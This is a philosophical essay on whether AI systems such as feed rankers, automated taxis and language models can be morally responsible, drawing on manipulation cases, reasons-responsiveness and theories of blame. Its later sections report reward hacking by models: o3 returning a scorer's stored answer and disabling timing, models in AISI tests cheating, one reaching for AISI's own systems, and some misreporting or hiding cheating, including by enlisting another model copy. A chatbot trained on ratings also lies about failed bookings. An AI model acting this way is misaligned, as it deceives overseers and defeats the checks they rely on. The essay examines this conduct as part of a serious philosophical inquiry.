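Keshet is right about the draw. But if a language model decides anything, it does so in computing the 70% and the 30%, before any number comes up. Turning off the randomness and always taking the likeliest word would leave that computation as it was. List would agree that randomness is irrelevant, since he doesn't think free will requires an unpredictable or indeterministic system. The dispute is about the computation, and there Keshet relies on a more general argument:

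1. Only an agent that can commit itself to a course of action is morally responsible.
2. To do that, it must have thoughts that mean something to it, and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So they are not morally responsible.

Keshet explains the second premise by comparing a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" when there isn't has made a mistake. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is only malfunctioning, because the reading means something only to us. Keshet likens a language model's output to the thermometer's reading. The same model can argue that people should keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

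Functionalists answer that a state counts as a belief because of what causes it and what it causes. On this view, the coding model believes a test is faulty if it has an internal state that reliably arises when the test is faulty, changes the model's predictions, and leads it to report the fault in one setting and work around it in another. It doesn't matter whether neurons or silicon produce the state. List borrows a related point from Dennett, that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, none of which has a mind, so if mindless parts ruled out agency, humans would not be agents.

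Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. That is true, but most functionalists already agree, because their theory is about the roles that states play inside the system. They wouldn't say that a giant table of stored answers has beliefs, however human its answers looked. Keshet's point does mean that they have to show a model has the right internal organisation, which good conversation alone won't do.

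A more serious problem is that Keshet's account of training leaves out the later stage of training on rewards, when models sample their own answers and can learn by trial and error to flatter or cheat. Keshet describes models that learn only to predict the next piece of human text, and says that sampling plays no part in training. Training on rewards gives a model's outputs a history of success and failure, which on the teleofunctionalist view can give internal states a function and so perhaps a meaning. This doesn't refute Keshet's conclusion, since a thermostat with a learning chip has such a history too. But the argument from next-word prediction doesn't cover the systems most likely to learn to cause harm from training on a metric.

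### A toddler, a dog and a ruthless taxi

Suppose a system has minimal agency. As Altehenger and Menges point out, so do toddlers and many animals, and it is an open question whether anyone can blame them. A toddler who breaks a greenhouse sees the glass, wants to hear it smash and throws a stone. The toddler is a counterexample to Harari's premise that whatever decides on a harmful course bears some of the blame. Harari could therefore be right that the algorithms decided to promote outrage and still be wrong that they share the blame.

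Altehenger and colleagues try to argue from agency to one limited form of blame. They imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying the traffic rules is usually profitable, but that breaking them is quicker when nobody is watching. One dark night he comes across a man lying in a narrow lane and drives over him, because turning round would take time. Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has learned the same things from the same metric, does the same. They argue that if Travis is ruthless because he is indifferent to the man's life, then so is Tesber. They claim only that the act is attributable to Tesber, so disapproval is appropriate, and not that Tesber deserves to suffer.

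To avoid blaming toddlers as well, they require that the lack of concern explain the act. A lack of rain explains a failed harvest, because it could easily have rained. The crops would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to Earth, but their not doing so doesn't explain the failed harvest, because they could not easily have done it. Similarly, a toddler could not easily have had a settled desire to avoid killing people, but Tesber could, because a programmer might have given it one.

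It is odd to hold this against Tesber. If a programmer left the desire out, that looks like a reason to blame the programmer. The condition also makes a system more open to blame the more easily someone else could have improved it. As a second answer, Altehenger and colleagues accept that toddlers and some animals are blameworthy in this weak sense, but deny that this matters much. That is more consistent, but the algorithms' share of blame in Myanmar would then be of the same kind as a vicious dog's.

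### Genes, orders and metrics

Another objection to blaming the system, even a very capable one, is that everything it did followed from code, data and a metric that it didn't choose. Harari replies that soldiers don't choose their genes or their orders either, but they still make decisions.

This is a good answer to the general principle that outside causes cancel responsibility, because that principle would leave nobody responsible for anything. The objection is also partly untrue, because much of a feed's data comes from viewers, so its conduct doesn't follow from its makers' choices alone.

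But the comparison treats two different influences as the same. Genes shape a soldier without his knowing it, whereas he can consider an order and refuse it, obey it badly or desert. A metric is closer to a drive that the soldier can never question than to an order, because the feed can't consider the metric and decide that something else matters more.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) illustrate the difference with the story of a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to feel uneasy, examines what he is doing and why, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing explains why he became a mercenary, but it didn't prevent him from changing. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone can imagine the same story about a robot.

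### Plum and Ernie

Philosophers have tested the effect of outside causes with stories about people whom someone else has manipulated into doing wrong. The stories belong to an older debate over determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think that people could be responsible even if determinism were true. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe the best-known argument against them, in which Derk Pereboom tells four versions of how Professor Plum comes to kill White:

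1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning selfish just before he makes up his mind.
2. They programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
3. He grew up in a selfish society, which taught him to reason that way.
4. He became selfish in the ordinary way, in a world where determinism is true.

In every version Plum can weigh reasons and acts on desires he endorses. Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the last one either. Michael McKenna starts from the last case instead. He argues that an open-minded person should at first be undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible and, if the cases don't differ in any way that matters, should end up undecided about the Plum with the button too.

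Harari's soldier belongs at the ordinary end of this series of cases, and a trained system belongs near the programmed Plum. Harari reasons from the soldier to the machine, but if Pereboom is right, the objection to blaming the machine also applies to the soldier. Anyone who wants to blame the soldier and excuse the machine has to find a difference somewhere in the series.

One candidate is that someone designed the machine. Alfred Mele's story of Ernie isolates this factor. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, builds a human embryo so that thirty years later the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act after careful thought. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) adds Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his parents conceived him in the usual way. Many people think that Ernie is less responsible than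 Bernie for the same act. If they are right, only Ernie's origin can explain the difference. According to *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, the philosopher Herdova thinks the difference is that Ernie is Diana's tool.

Another case counts against that explanation. While a kind woman called Natalie sleeps, a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, thinks it over and does it. Nobody used Natalie, so if she isn't responsible, there must be some other reason.

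These stories are also limited because Plum, Ernie and Natalie are normal adults in every respect except how they came by their values. We can learn from them whether design would excuse a machine that met every other requirement for responsibility, but not whether any machine meets those other requirements.

### Hakli and Mäkelä against robot responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that limit, but grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They say even that robot wouldn't be responsible, because of how it got those capacities.

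They rely on another of Mele's stories. Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's without Beth's knowledge. Afterwards the two women think alike, and Beth sincerely approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, so autonomy must depend partly on a person's history. A value fails his test if something other than the person put it there and the person can't get rid of it.

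Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to learning. A robot that learns by trial and error may surprise its designers, but it can't learn without a reward function to maximise. Its designers supply that function and the robot can't discard it, so everything it learns serves a goal that other people set.

That describes the simple feed exactly, but it is less convincing as a claim about every possible robot. Beth is a poor model for a robot, since the brainwashers destroyed values she had worked out for herself and a new robot has none to destroy. In that respect, a new robot is more like a baby. Babies are born with a dislike of pain and a need for company that they didn't choose and mostly can't lose, yet we think the adults they become can still be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on the kind of outside influence, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to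 upbringing. But they also say that the influence needn't come from an agent. If a process with no agent behind it can undermine responsibility, it is hard to explain why evolution hasn't undermined ours.

Altehenger and colleagues add that the argument, even if it succeeds, rules out only some senses of responsibility. Even if evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless, he is still ruthless, so disapproving of him is appropriate whether or not punishing him would be fair. By the same reasoning, Tesber's programming would rule out accountability but not attributability.

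Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, looks for a middle position, on which design cancels an agent's responsibility only when another agent's action is the "causal source" of what the designed agent does. The causal source is the earlier factor with the most stable connection to the action, meaning the one that would still make the difference across the widest range of circumstances. For most designed systems, that factor is another agent's action. Gudmunsen suggests that artificial agents might be an exception if they evolved, because the source of their conduct would then be a blind process.

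The simple feed fails whether we trace its behavior to the metric, which the managers chose, or to the viewers, who are agents as well. It might have shown calm posts with a different metric, and it would have with different viewers. Natalie's storm is again a difficulty, because it suggests that a blind source can excuse someone too. A person would still have to set up the evolution and decide what counted as success.

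Being made by others therefore seems to be the wrong thing to focus on. The mercenary who became a peace activist is responsible for his later life because he could examine what his father had instilled in him and reject it. A robot that could do the same with its reward function could fairly be considered responsible, whoever built it. The feed can't do this, and having no maker wouldn't make it any more responsible.

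### A programmed ranker and a trained one

Another question is whether it matters that the system learned the harmful pattern instead of being programmed with it. Two rankers could behave identically, each filling 95% of the feed with outraged posts, so that no viewer could tell them apart. A programmer might have written a line of code that makes the first one do this. The second might have learned to do it from clicks before its developers stopped the learning and put it to work.

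The programmed ranker's programmer chose outrage and can't claim to be surprised by the harm. The developers of the trained ranker chose engagement, so what they answer for depends on whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. The trained ranker itself comes closer to minimal agency, because it contains estimates of what viewers will do, while the programmed one contains only an instruction.

The programmer could easily remove that difference by reading about the trained ranker and typing its two estimates, 0.04 and 0.06, into a copy of its code. The two programs would then be identical except for their histories, like Ernie and Bernie, and it would be strange if one shared the blame for a riot while the other was only a tool.

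The theories mostly agree that whether a system learned a harmful behavior or was programmed with it makes no difference to whether it is responsible. For Hakli and Mäkelä, people fixed the goal in both cases. Altehenger and colleagues allow that a desire can come from a programmer or from learning. Mele thinks history matters, but he means a history of reflecting on one's values, and keeping a running average of clicks is not that kind of reflection. So Harari's point that nobody ordered the algorithms to spread outrage is a reason to look again at what the managers knew, but not to move any blame onto the algorithms.

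The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to say that failed bookings had gone through. A firm could get the same lie from an ordinary model by adding a line to its instructions, but that model would stop lying if the line were deleted, whereas the trained chatbot would take its habit into the next conversation. In that sense the lie belongs more to the trained chatbot, much as a lie belongs more to a habitual liar than to an actor reading a script. But the habit doesn't have to come from trial and error. If a developer wrote a thousand such lies by hand and trained a model to imitate them, the habit would be just as much the model's own.

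## Whether the system can recognise and heed reasons against harm

The chatbot that learned to lie about failed bookings has a bad habit, as many people do. We hold people responsible for their bad habits mainly because they can see what is wrong with a habit and stop. Philosophers call this ability reasons-responsiveness. An agent has it if it can recognise reasons for and against doing something, and change what it does because of them. The mercenary who became a peace activist had this ability. Toddlers have very little of it, which is probably why nobody seriously blames them.

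### Seeing a reason and acting on it

The best-known account comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They call the process that produced an act, such as deliberation or habit, its mechanism. They ask what the agent would do if the mechanism stayed the same but the reasons changed. They distinguish recognising a reason from reacting to it, and set a higher standard for recognition.

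To meet that standard, an agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could make sense of, and some of those reasons must be moral. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) illustrates the need for such a pattern with Eric, who is thinking of buying a Super Bowl ticket. He counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy, but not a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. He is right about $1,000, but he can't have understood why the price matters.

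For reaction, one case is enough. There only has to be some possible situation in which the same mechanism, given a good enough reason to do otherwise, would lead the agent to do otherwise. Coates and Swenson imagine Marcia, who is depressed and stays on the couch when she has promised to collect you from the airport. She knows she should go. She would have got up if the flat had been on fire, or for a million dollars, so she meets the standard and bears some responsibility. Thomas breaks the same promise to watch a film he has seen many times. Coates and Swenson think he is more responsible than Marcia, because a much smaller change in his situation would have got him out of the door. (Some critics, including Michael McKenna, think that one possible case is too few.)

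On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the reason that moves an agent need not be moral. A thief who would stop only if a police officer walked in still meets their standard for reacting to reasons, and he meets their standard for recognising reasons if he can see that stealing wrongs the owner.

### A feed and a riot

Suppose the outraged posts in the simple feed lead to a riot in which ten people die. The feed has no way to receive or store this information, because it holds only two estimates and receives only a one or a zero each time it shows a post. A manager who wants it to show different posts has to change the reward, for instance by subtracting 0.03 each time it shows an outraged post. The estimate for outraged posts then falls from 0.06 to 0.03, below the 0.04 for calm posts, and the feed switches to calm ones. It would have switched in the same way if nobody had died and the manager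 had just disliked the outraged posts.

The feed tracks differences in engagement far more consistently than Eric tracks prices. But engagement is the only consideration it can recognise, and Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise some moral reasons. The feed therefore fails on recognition, and the fact that it adjusts when engagement changes doesn't make up for that.

Larger rankers can do a little better. A company can train a second model to score posts for hate speech and have the ranker push high scorers down the feed. The system then represents a morally important feature. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such features are only proxies. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will be another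 case that nobody thought of. A hate-speech score has the same weakness. The ranker may bury a post that quotes a threat to warn the people threatened, whereas a human editor who knew the rule's purpose would leave the post up.

### Whether language models notice what matters

A user can describe the riot to a language-model agent in a sentence, without first turning it into a penalty. The model can explain why the riot is a reason to show fewer outraged posts, and perhaps show fewer. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy concludes that language models easily meet the requirement to consider reasons, because people can persuade them by argument and good arguments work better than bad ones.

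Most tests of moral reasoning make reasons against harm easier to recognise, so passing them doesn't show that a model can easily recognise such reasons in practice. *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. An agent at work may have to notice, without that help, that a payment in a spreadsheet looks like a bribe.

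MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 study in which Kilov and colleagues tested models on two kinds of scenario. On standard scenarios, models generally did better than people without special training, and GPT-4o was significantly ahead on four of five measures. The researchers then wrote new scenarios, hiding the important facts among irrelevant details and avoiding morally loaded words. On these, several models did significantly worse than people.

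Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a problem closer to Eric's. Models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to small changes of wording, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". No outsider could make sense of a moral judgement that depends on the label. Newer models may well be more consistent, but these results show why a few sensible answers aren't enough to establish a pattern.

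### Models that know the rule and break it

Tests on which models cheat give evidence about whether they heed reasons as well as whether they recognise them. In one task described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to write a very fast program for a calculation. Its code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and switched off a step the scorer needed to measure the running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted.

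METR contrasts o3 with an older program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and found a way to score points without racing properly. That program had no concept of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was cheating. The simple feed likewise lacks the understanding it would need to know that it was causing harm.

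METR also tried giving o3 reasons not to cheat, adding different instructions to another task and running each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR suspects the model could tell the story was made up. METR paid its human testers more for better scores, but knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

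In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results from tests in which newer models had to break into simulated computer systems while following certain rules. Every model cheated in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model given that task ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

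AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or against the rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Models that did report the action often called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding. AISI also read the reasoning that models write while they work, which often didn't mention the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating, then held back in some cases and went ahead in others.

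The cases where a model held back look like what Fischer and Ravizza require, but they are hard to interpret because the software picks a model's words partly at random. Suppose a model avoids a forbidden shortcut in 6 of 20 runs. If it avoids the shortcut just as often when the rules allow it, the rule made no difference, even if the model mentioned the rule every time. If it always takes the shortcut when the rules allow it, the rule probably explains all six. To tell whether a model reacts to a reason, researchers have to add or remove the reason and compare how often the model holds back. METR's trial of different instructions did roughly that, and o3's behaviour hardly changed.

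Other models do better than o3, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases even though it had seen other models get away with cheating. Even o3 might meet Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reacting to reasons, because it would presumably have stopped cheating if cheating had scored zero, much as some thieves stop only for the police. If o3 really recognised what was wrong with cheating, it would be more like a bad agent than like the feed.

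### What an answer shows about knowledge

o3's ten "no" answers showed that it could classify the plan correctly when asked, but METR asked afterwards, so the answers didn't show that the classification played any part in making the plan. Similarly, a driver who sees a photograph of his car on a double yellow line can say that it shouldn't be there, even if he didn't notice the lines when he parked.

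A denial is no better as evidence of ignorance. The model may have misread the rules, or it may have learned in training that people give higher ratings to work that sounds finished and proper. Developers can also train models to admit things. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. Such reports could help people catch cheating. But once developers train for admissions, the number of admissions tells us a lot about the training and much less about what the model knew when it acted. (Children also learn to own up partly because their parents reward it, so a trained confession can still be true.)

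A model's behaviour before anyone questions it is better evidence than its later answers. o3 wrote code that returned the scorer's answer only when the scorer was present and otherwise did the real calculation, and o3's comments in the code explained the difference. OpenAI also let METR see some of the private reasoning behind o3's cheating, and it closely matched what the model had described openly. In those cases, at least, the model had not made up an explanation afterwards.

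In its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide the evidence. Such attempts to hide cheating are hard to explain unless the model represented, in some form, that people would object.

Knowing that people will object is different from knowing why. A dog that takes a chewed slipper behind the sofa may have learned that people will object, but it certainly hasn't learned why. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) reports that the researcher May draws a similar distinction for language models. Moral performance is giving appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. There is now fairly good evidence that some models know the rules they break, but much less that they understand what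 the rules are for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that good answers don't show that a model cares about the people affected. On one theory of blame, though, a lack of concern is enough to make a system blameworthy.

### Indifference as a ground for blame

A passenger who smirks and pours coffee on her neighbour shows something bad about herself that she would not show by spilling it in turbulence. Philosophers use the term "quality of will" for what such an act shows about the agent, which can be good, bad or missing.

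Altehenger and colleagues use this idea to make the best case so far for blaming a machine. They adopt a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means wanting it for its own sake. An agent is then to blame for an act if either of these explains it:

- the agent wants something bad for its own sake, or
- the agent has no desire for something good.

The good thing can be something specific, such as telling the truth, relieving suffering or not killing people, rather than morality as a whole. A combat drone whose only aim in battle was to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would show ill will. A care robot that wanted to relieve suffering for its own sake would show good will. Travis, the taxi driver who runs over a man in a lane to save time, shows neither, since he has nothing against the man and only wants the money. His indifference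 is enough to make him ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber, an automated taxi that does the same thing for profit, is ruthless too.

Most theories of desire allow that Tesber wants profit. If Tesber can have desires, then it literally lacks a desire to avoid killing people. Many people will object that a machine is indifferent only in the way the sea is indifferent to sailors, but the sea doesn't want anything. To answer the separate question of whether such a lack is grounds for blame, Altehenger and colleagues rely on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which they don't fully defend.

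They also consider the worry that Travis may be a psychopath and so not responsible. They answer that many philosophers hold psychopaths responsible in the sense of attributability, even if they doubt that punishing them is fair. They tell readers who find it absurd to blame a taxi even in this limited sense that something must be wrong with either the theory of blame or the standard theories of desire, and that it would be interesting to know which.

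Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, comes close to reversing the argument by holding that AI systems can be accountable if they are strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. When a committed system runs short of resources, it changes its methods so that it still does as well as it can, much as a tired nurse who cares about her patients starts writing down doses she normally works out in her head. Researchers could test for this by giving a system less time or memory. Tesber might show great commitment to profit in such a test and none to keeping people alive. It would then seem not to be an accountable agent, because of the same indifference that makes it ruthless on the other view. Both views can be right if they concern different senses of responsibility, since a system might be ruthless without being the kind of agent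 that owes anyone better conduct.

### Indifferent or blind

Travis knows that there is a man in the lane. Another driver might take the same shape for a bag of rubbish and drive over it, also to save time. He may have been careless, but he isn't ruthless. If both drivers had strongly wished not to kill anyone, Travis would have stopped, but the other driver would still have gone on because he didn't think there was anyone to kill. A lack of concern therefore explains Travis's act but not the other driver's, and Altehenger and colleagues agree that we can blame an agent for an act only if a lack of concern explains it.

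The simple feed is like the second driver. Even if someone could give it a desire that nobody should get hurt, it would keep showing outraged posts, because it can't tell that a post hurts anyone. It can't detect people's interests, so it can't be indifferent to them in the sense that matters here. The same is true of Facebook's ranker in Myanmar, unless something in it represented harm to the Rohingya, and nobody has produced evidence that anything did. Arpaly, whose theory Altehenger and colleagues adopt, accepted a limit of this kind. Véliz quotes her remark that we can't blame a creature that can't be expected to notice what matters morally, "any more than an elephant can be expected to perceive legal factors".

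Tesber is harder to classify. It detects a man and infers that nobody will learn what happened, so it represents a good deal about its surroundings. But "man" might only be its label for a kind of obstacle that leads to fines when someone is watching. If Tesber already represents the fact that its wheels will kill the man, it lacks only the desire not to kill people, which a programmer could have added, and "indifferent" is a fair description. If it doesn't represent that fact, the programmer would have to add that knowledge as well, and ignorance explains the death at least as well as indifference does.

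Of the systems researchers have trained, the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' therapy test is the best candidate for indifference. It encouraged harmful habits only in the few users who would reward it for doing so. It could easily have treated them better, since it gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. With those few, a high rating had come to outweigh whatever made it advise the others well. We would say that a person who acted this way didn't care. We can say the same of the chatbot only if it represents its users' interests, and the experiment doesn't show whether it does or has only learned which advice suits which kind of user.

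### Understanding pain without feeling it

Some philosophers think that any system without feelings must be blind in this way, however much it knows. They hold that moral agency requires consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues against them by imagining a team that wants to build a robot moral agent but has no way to make it conscious. Semler thinks the team could still give the robot all four abilities that moral agency requires.

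The robot must be able to act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. These don't seem to need feelings. A traveller packs her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, without any sensation of believing it. The robot must also have moral concepts, including the concept of pain. It would never know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

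The robot must then respond to moral reasons. In Semler's example, a man called Aleks is choosing between two ways home. He has to notice that the shorter one would injure a bystander, count this against it, and take the longer one. People often feel something as they do this, but Semler argues that none of the steps depends on the feeling. For instance, a robot could identify pain from its effects on the body. Finally, the robot must understand why acts are wrong, which Semler explains largely in terms of abilities such as following an explanation, giving one in its own words and applying it to a new case.

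Véliz argues that a being that can't feel pleasure or pain can't properly recognise or heed reasons against harm. Her "moral zombies" are imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. If you tell one that it is hurting you by standing on your foot, it will step off. Véliz doubts that it does so for the reason you gave, since it has no idea what hurting is. Its values would be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and she holds that a being that doesn't value anything can't act for moral reasons.

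Véliz supports this with the case of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but feel no guilt and little sympathy. She follows philosophers who hold that psychopaths can't treat moral reasons as reasons and so aren't full moral agents. She also cites research suggesting that the psychopaths who tolerate the most pain tend to be the most callous.

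Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality well enough but be bad at heeding it. If they aren't moral agents, the reason could be that they have trouble governing themselves rationally, not that they lack feeling. Besides, people often understand harms they have never felt. A man can see what is wrong with how his office treats women, and many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus.

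These examples don't quite answer Véliz's point. She claims only that we must have felt some pain, not the same pain as someone else, and everyone in Semler's examples has felt some. Semler admits that no known being understands morality without any consciousness, and that the claim that one could is therefore partly speculative. Semler responds that the burden is on Véliz's side to explain why one small experience of pain would give an agent an understanding of refugees, betrayal and octopuses that no amount of knowledge about them could.

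It is fair to demand that explanation, but the demand doesn't show that none can be given. Véliz begins one by arguing that nothing matters to a being without feelings, so nothing can be a reason for it. Semler replies that the robot could want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires for others than for itself, since it would get no pleasure from serving its own interests. Whether such a desire amounts to caring is much the same question as whether Tesber's lack of one amounts to indifference.

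Part of Véliz's case is also out of date, because users now regularly change what language models do by arguing with them. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it one way or another. That users can do this removes one difference between such models and people, but whether the models can feel is a separate question.

Semler doesn't suggest that current systems qualify, and argues elsewhere that existing language models have no mental states. Semler also concedes that theories that give emotions a central place in responsibility, such as Strawson's, would exclude even the robot in the thought experiment. That robot could not feel sorry, though it could know that it had done wrong, explain why, and offer to pay for the damage.

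## Blaming, punishing and retraining a system

According to the moral influence theory, an agent is responsible for an act if praise and blame, or reward and punishment, can improve its future conduct. The philosopher Moritz Schlick gave the classic version in 1930, and J. J. C. Smart defended a similar one in 1961. The theory seems to fit trial-and-error learners unusually well, because they learn from rewards and penalties. Under this theory, a system that can't feel sorry could still be responsible if it can learn from a penalty.

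### Schlick and the stolen chops

Schlick wanted to show that people can be responsible even if everything they do has a cause. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that Schlick thought revenge was a barbaric reason to punish anyone. He saw punishment as a form of education, which gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and gives other people a motive not to copy it. In his view, the person responsible is the one we should punish for the punishment to work. If someone commits a crime because of a threat, we blame the person who made the threat, since we want to change that person's behaviour.

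The theory supports a short argument for blaming a machine:

1. An agent is responsible for an act if reward and punishment can improve its motives for acts of that kind.
2. Rewards and penalties can improve the motives of a system that learns by trial and error.
3. So such a system is responsible for harm that it learned to cause.

A penalty of 0.03 for each outraged post was enough to make the simple feed switch to calm posts. If the feed's estimates count as motives, it would therefore be responsible for a riot it cannot represent.

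Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, objected that Schlick's theory makes a dog morally responsible for running off with the chops meant for its master's lunch, since punishment can teach it not to. The theory makes infants responsible for the same reason, and hardly anyone believes either conclusion. Campbell thought we excuse the dog because its act was part of an unbroken chain of causes, whereas responsible people can break such a chain. A simpler explanation, which also covers the feed, is that the dog can't understand what is wrong with stealing.

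Campbell also objected that we hold dead people responsible for what they did, though nobody can improve them now. And we might punish a sincere but muddled man to stop him from doing something dangerous that he considers his duty, without thinking him wicked. Bonicalzi defends Schlick against the first objection by saying that punishing the agent only has to be possible in theory. Campbell had already considered that reply and thought it gave up Schlick's main idea, which was to control future conduct. Without that reply, Schlick's view would let a company end a model's responsibility for a disaster by deleting the model.

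Schlick's treatment of threats also suggests another target, the managers who chose engagement as the metric. Fining them gives them a motive to change the metric in every feed they run, and gives managers elsewhere a motive to check theirs, whereas a penalty in one feed's reward changes only that feed. Schlick set aside remote causes, such as a great-grandparent's bad influence, partly because they are usually out of reach. Managers are within reach, so someone who accepts his theory has good reason to start with them.

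### Do people learn from blame any differently?

Another objection is that a penalty changes the system's behaviour without giving it a moral reason to change. A parent who says "that hurt your sister" gives a child a reason to stop, while subtracting 0.03 only makes outraged posts score worse.

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) doubts that blame among people works so differently. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to finish watching a match. The friend finds out and resents it, which hurts the man, and he may keep future promises to avoid being hurt again. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so avoiding resentment is an extra, non-moral reason to keep promises. We also can't see other people's motives, so someone who helps to impress onlookers gets much the same approval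 as someone who cares. Gogoshin concludes that "we are programming one another", and that a robot able to follow moral rules reliably would meet the standard we actually apply to people.

Gogoshin is probably right that a lot of moral education is conditioning. Under Gogoshin's standard for responsibility, though, the machines responsible for harm they learned to cause would mostly be the well-behaved ones, which is an odd result. The standard requires the capacity to follow moral norms reliably, and Gogoshin thinks that adults who consistently break those norms lack it. A feed that consistently promotes outrage would therefore not qualify as responsible, while a coding model that cheats now and then might.

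People and machines can also learn the wrong lesson from penalties. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), Gogoshin warns that people may come to care more about avoiding censure than about avoiding harm. To see how this could happen with a chatbot, suppose, using invented numbers, that users rate a lie about a booking 9 and the truth 4. The firm catches a fifth of the lies and subtracts 30 points for each one it catches. The lie now scores 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 3 on average, which is less than the truth. But if the firm catches a subtler lie only one time in twenty, that lie averages 9 − 0.05 × 30 = 7.5, and training will favour it if the chatbot ever tries it. Williams and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they screened out their chatbot's lies.

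### Resenting a person and managing a thing

Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), thought that people who defend blame only by its good effects explain why it is useful but not why anyone deserves it. If a neighbour insults you, you resent the ill will and expect better from a person. If you instead take the objective attitude to the neighbour, as parents do to a toddler, you no longer expect better in the same sense.

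Training a model is an almost pure example of the objective attitude. An engineer who raises a penalty from 0.02 to 0.03 doesn't resent the feed or expect an apology from it.

Users get angry with machines. Tollon imagines a phone that shows an error just as its owner is about to buy discounted running shoes. The frustration is reasonable, but anger at an agent also includes a wish to get back at it, and throwing the phone at the wall would not be revenge. Tollon thinks the same is true of anger at AI, because existing systems can't weigh other people's interests and so can't show too little regard for them. That seems right about the feed but is less certain for language models. Some can describe those interests in detail, though nobody has established that the models care about them.

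### Which uses of blame survive

Altehenger and Menges set aside whether a system deserves blame and ask whether blaming it would do any good. They argue that blame has several valuable functions, and that we have some reason to blame AI systems if enough of these survive. Other considerations can outweigh that reason. Their verdicts are roughly these:

| Function of blame | Example among people | With a system as the target |
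|---|---|---|
| Retribution | A bully suffers for what he did | Fails, because blame doesn't harm the system |
| Changing behaviour | A colleague stops interrupting after complaints | Works if the system learns from complaints, or if a supervisor reprograms it |
| Conversation | A friend explains a cruel joke and apologises | Mostly fails with the system, but people can discuss its conduct with one another |
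| Protest | A tenant refuses to put up with threats | Survives |
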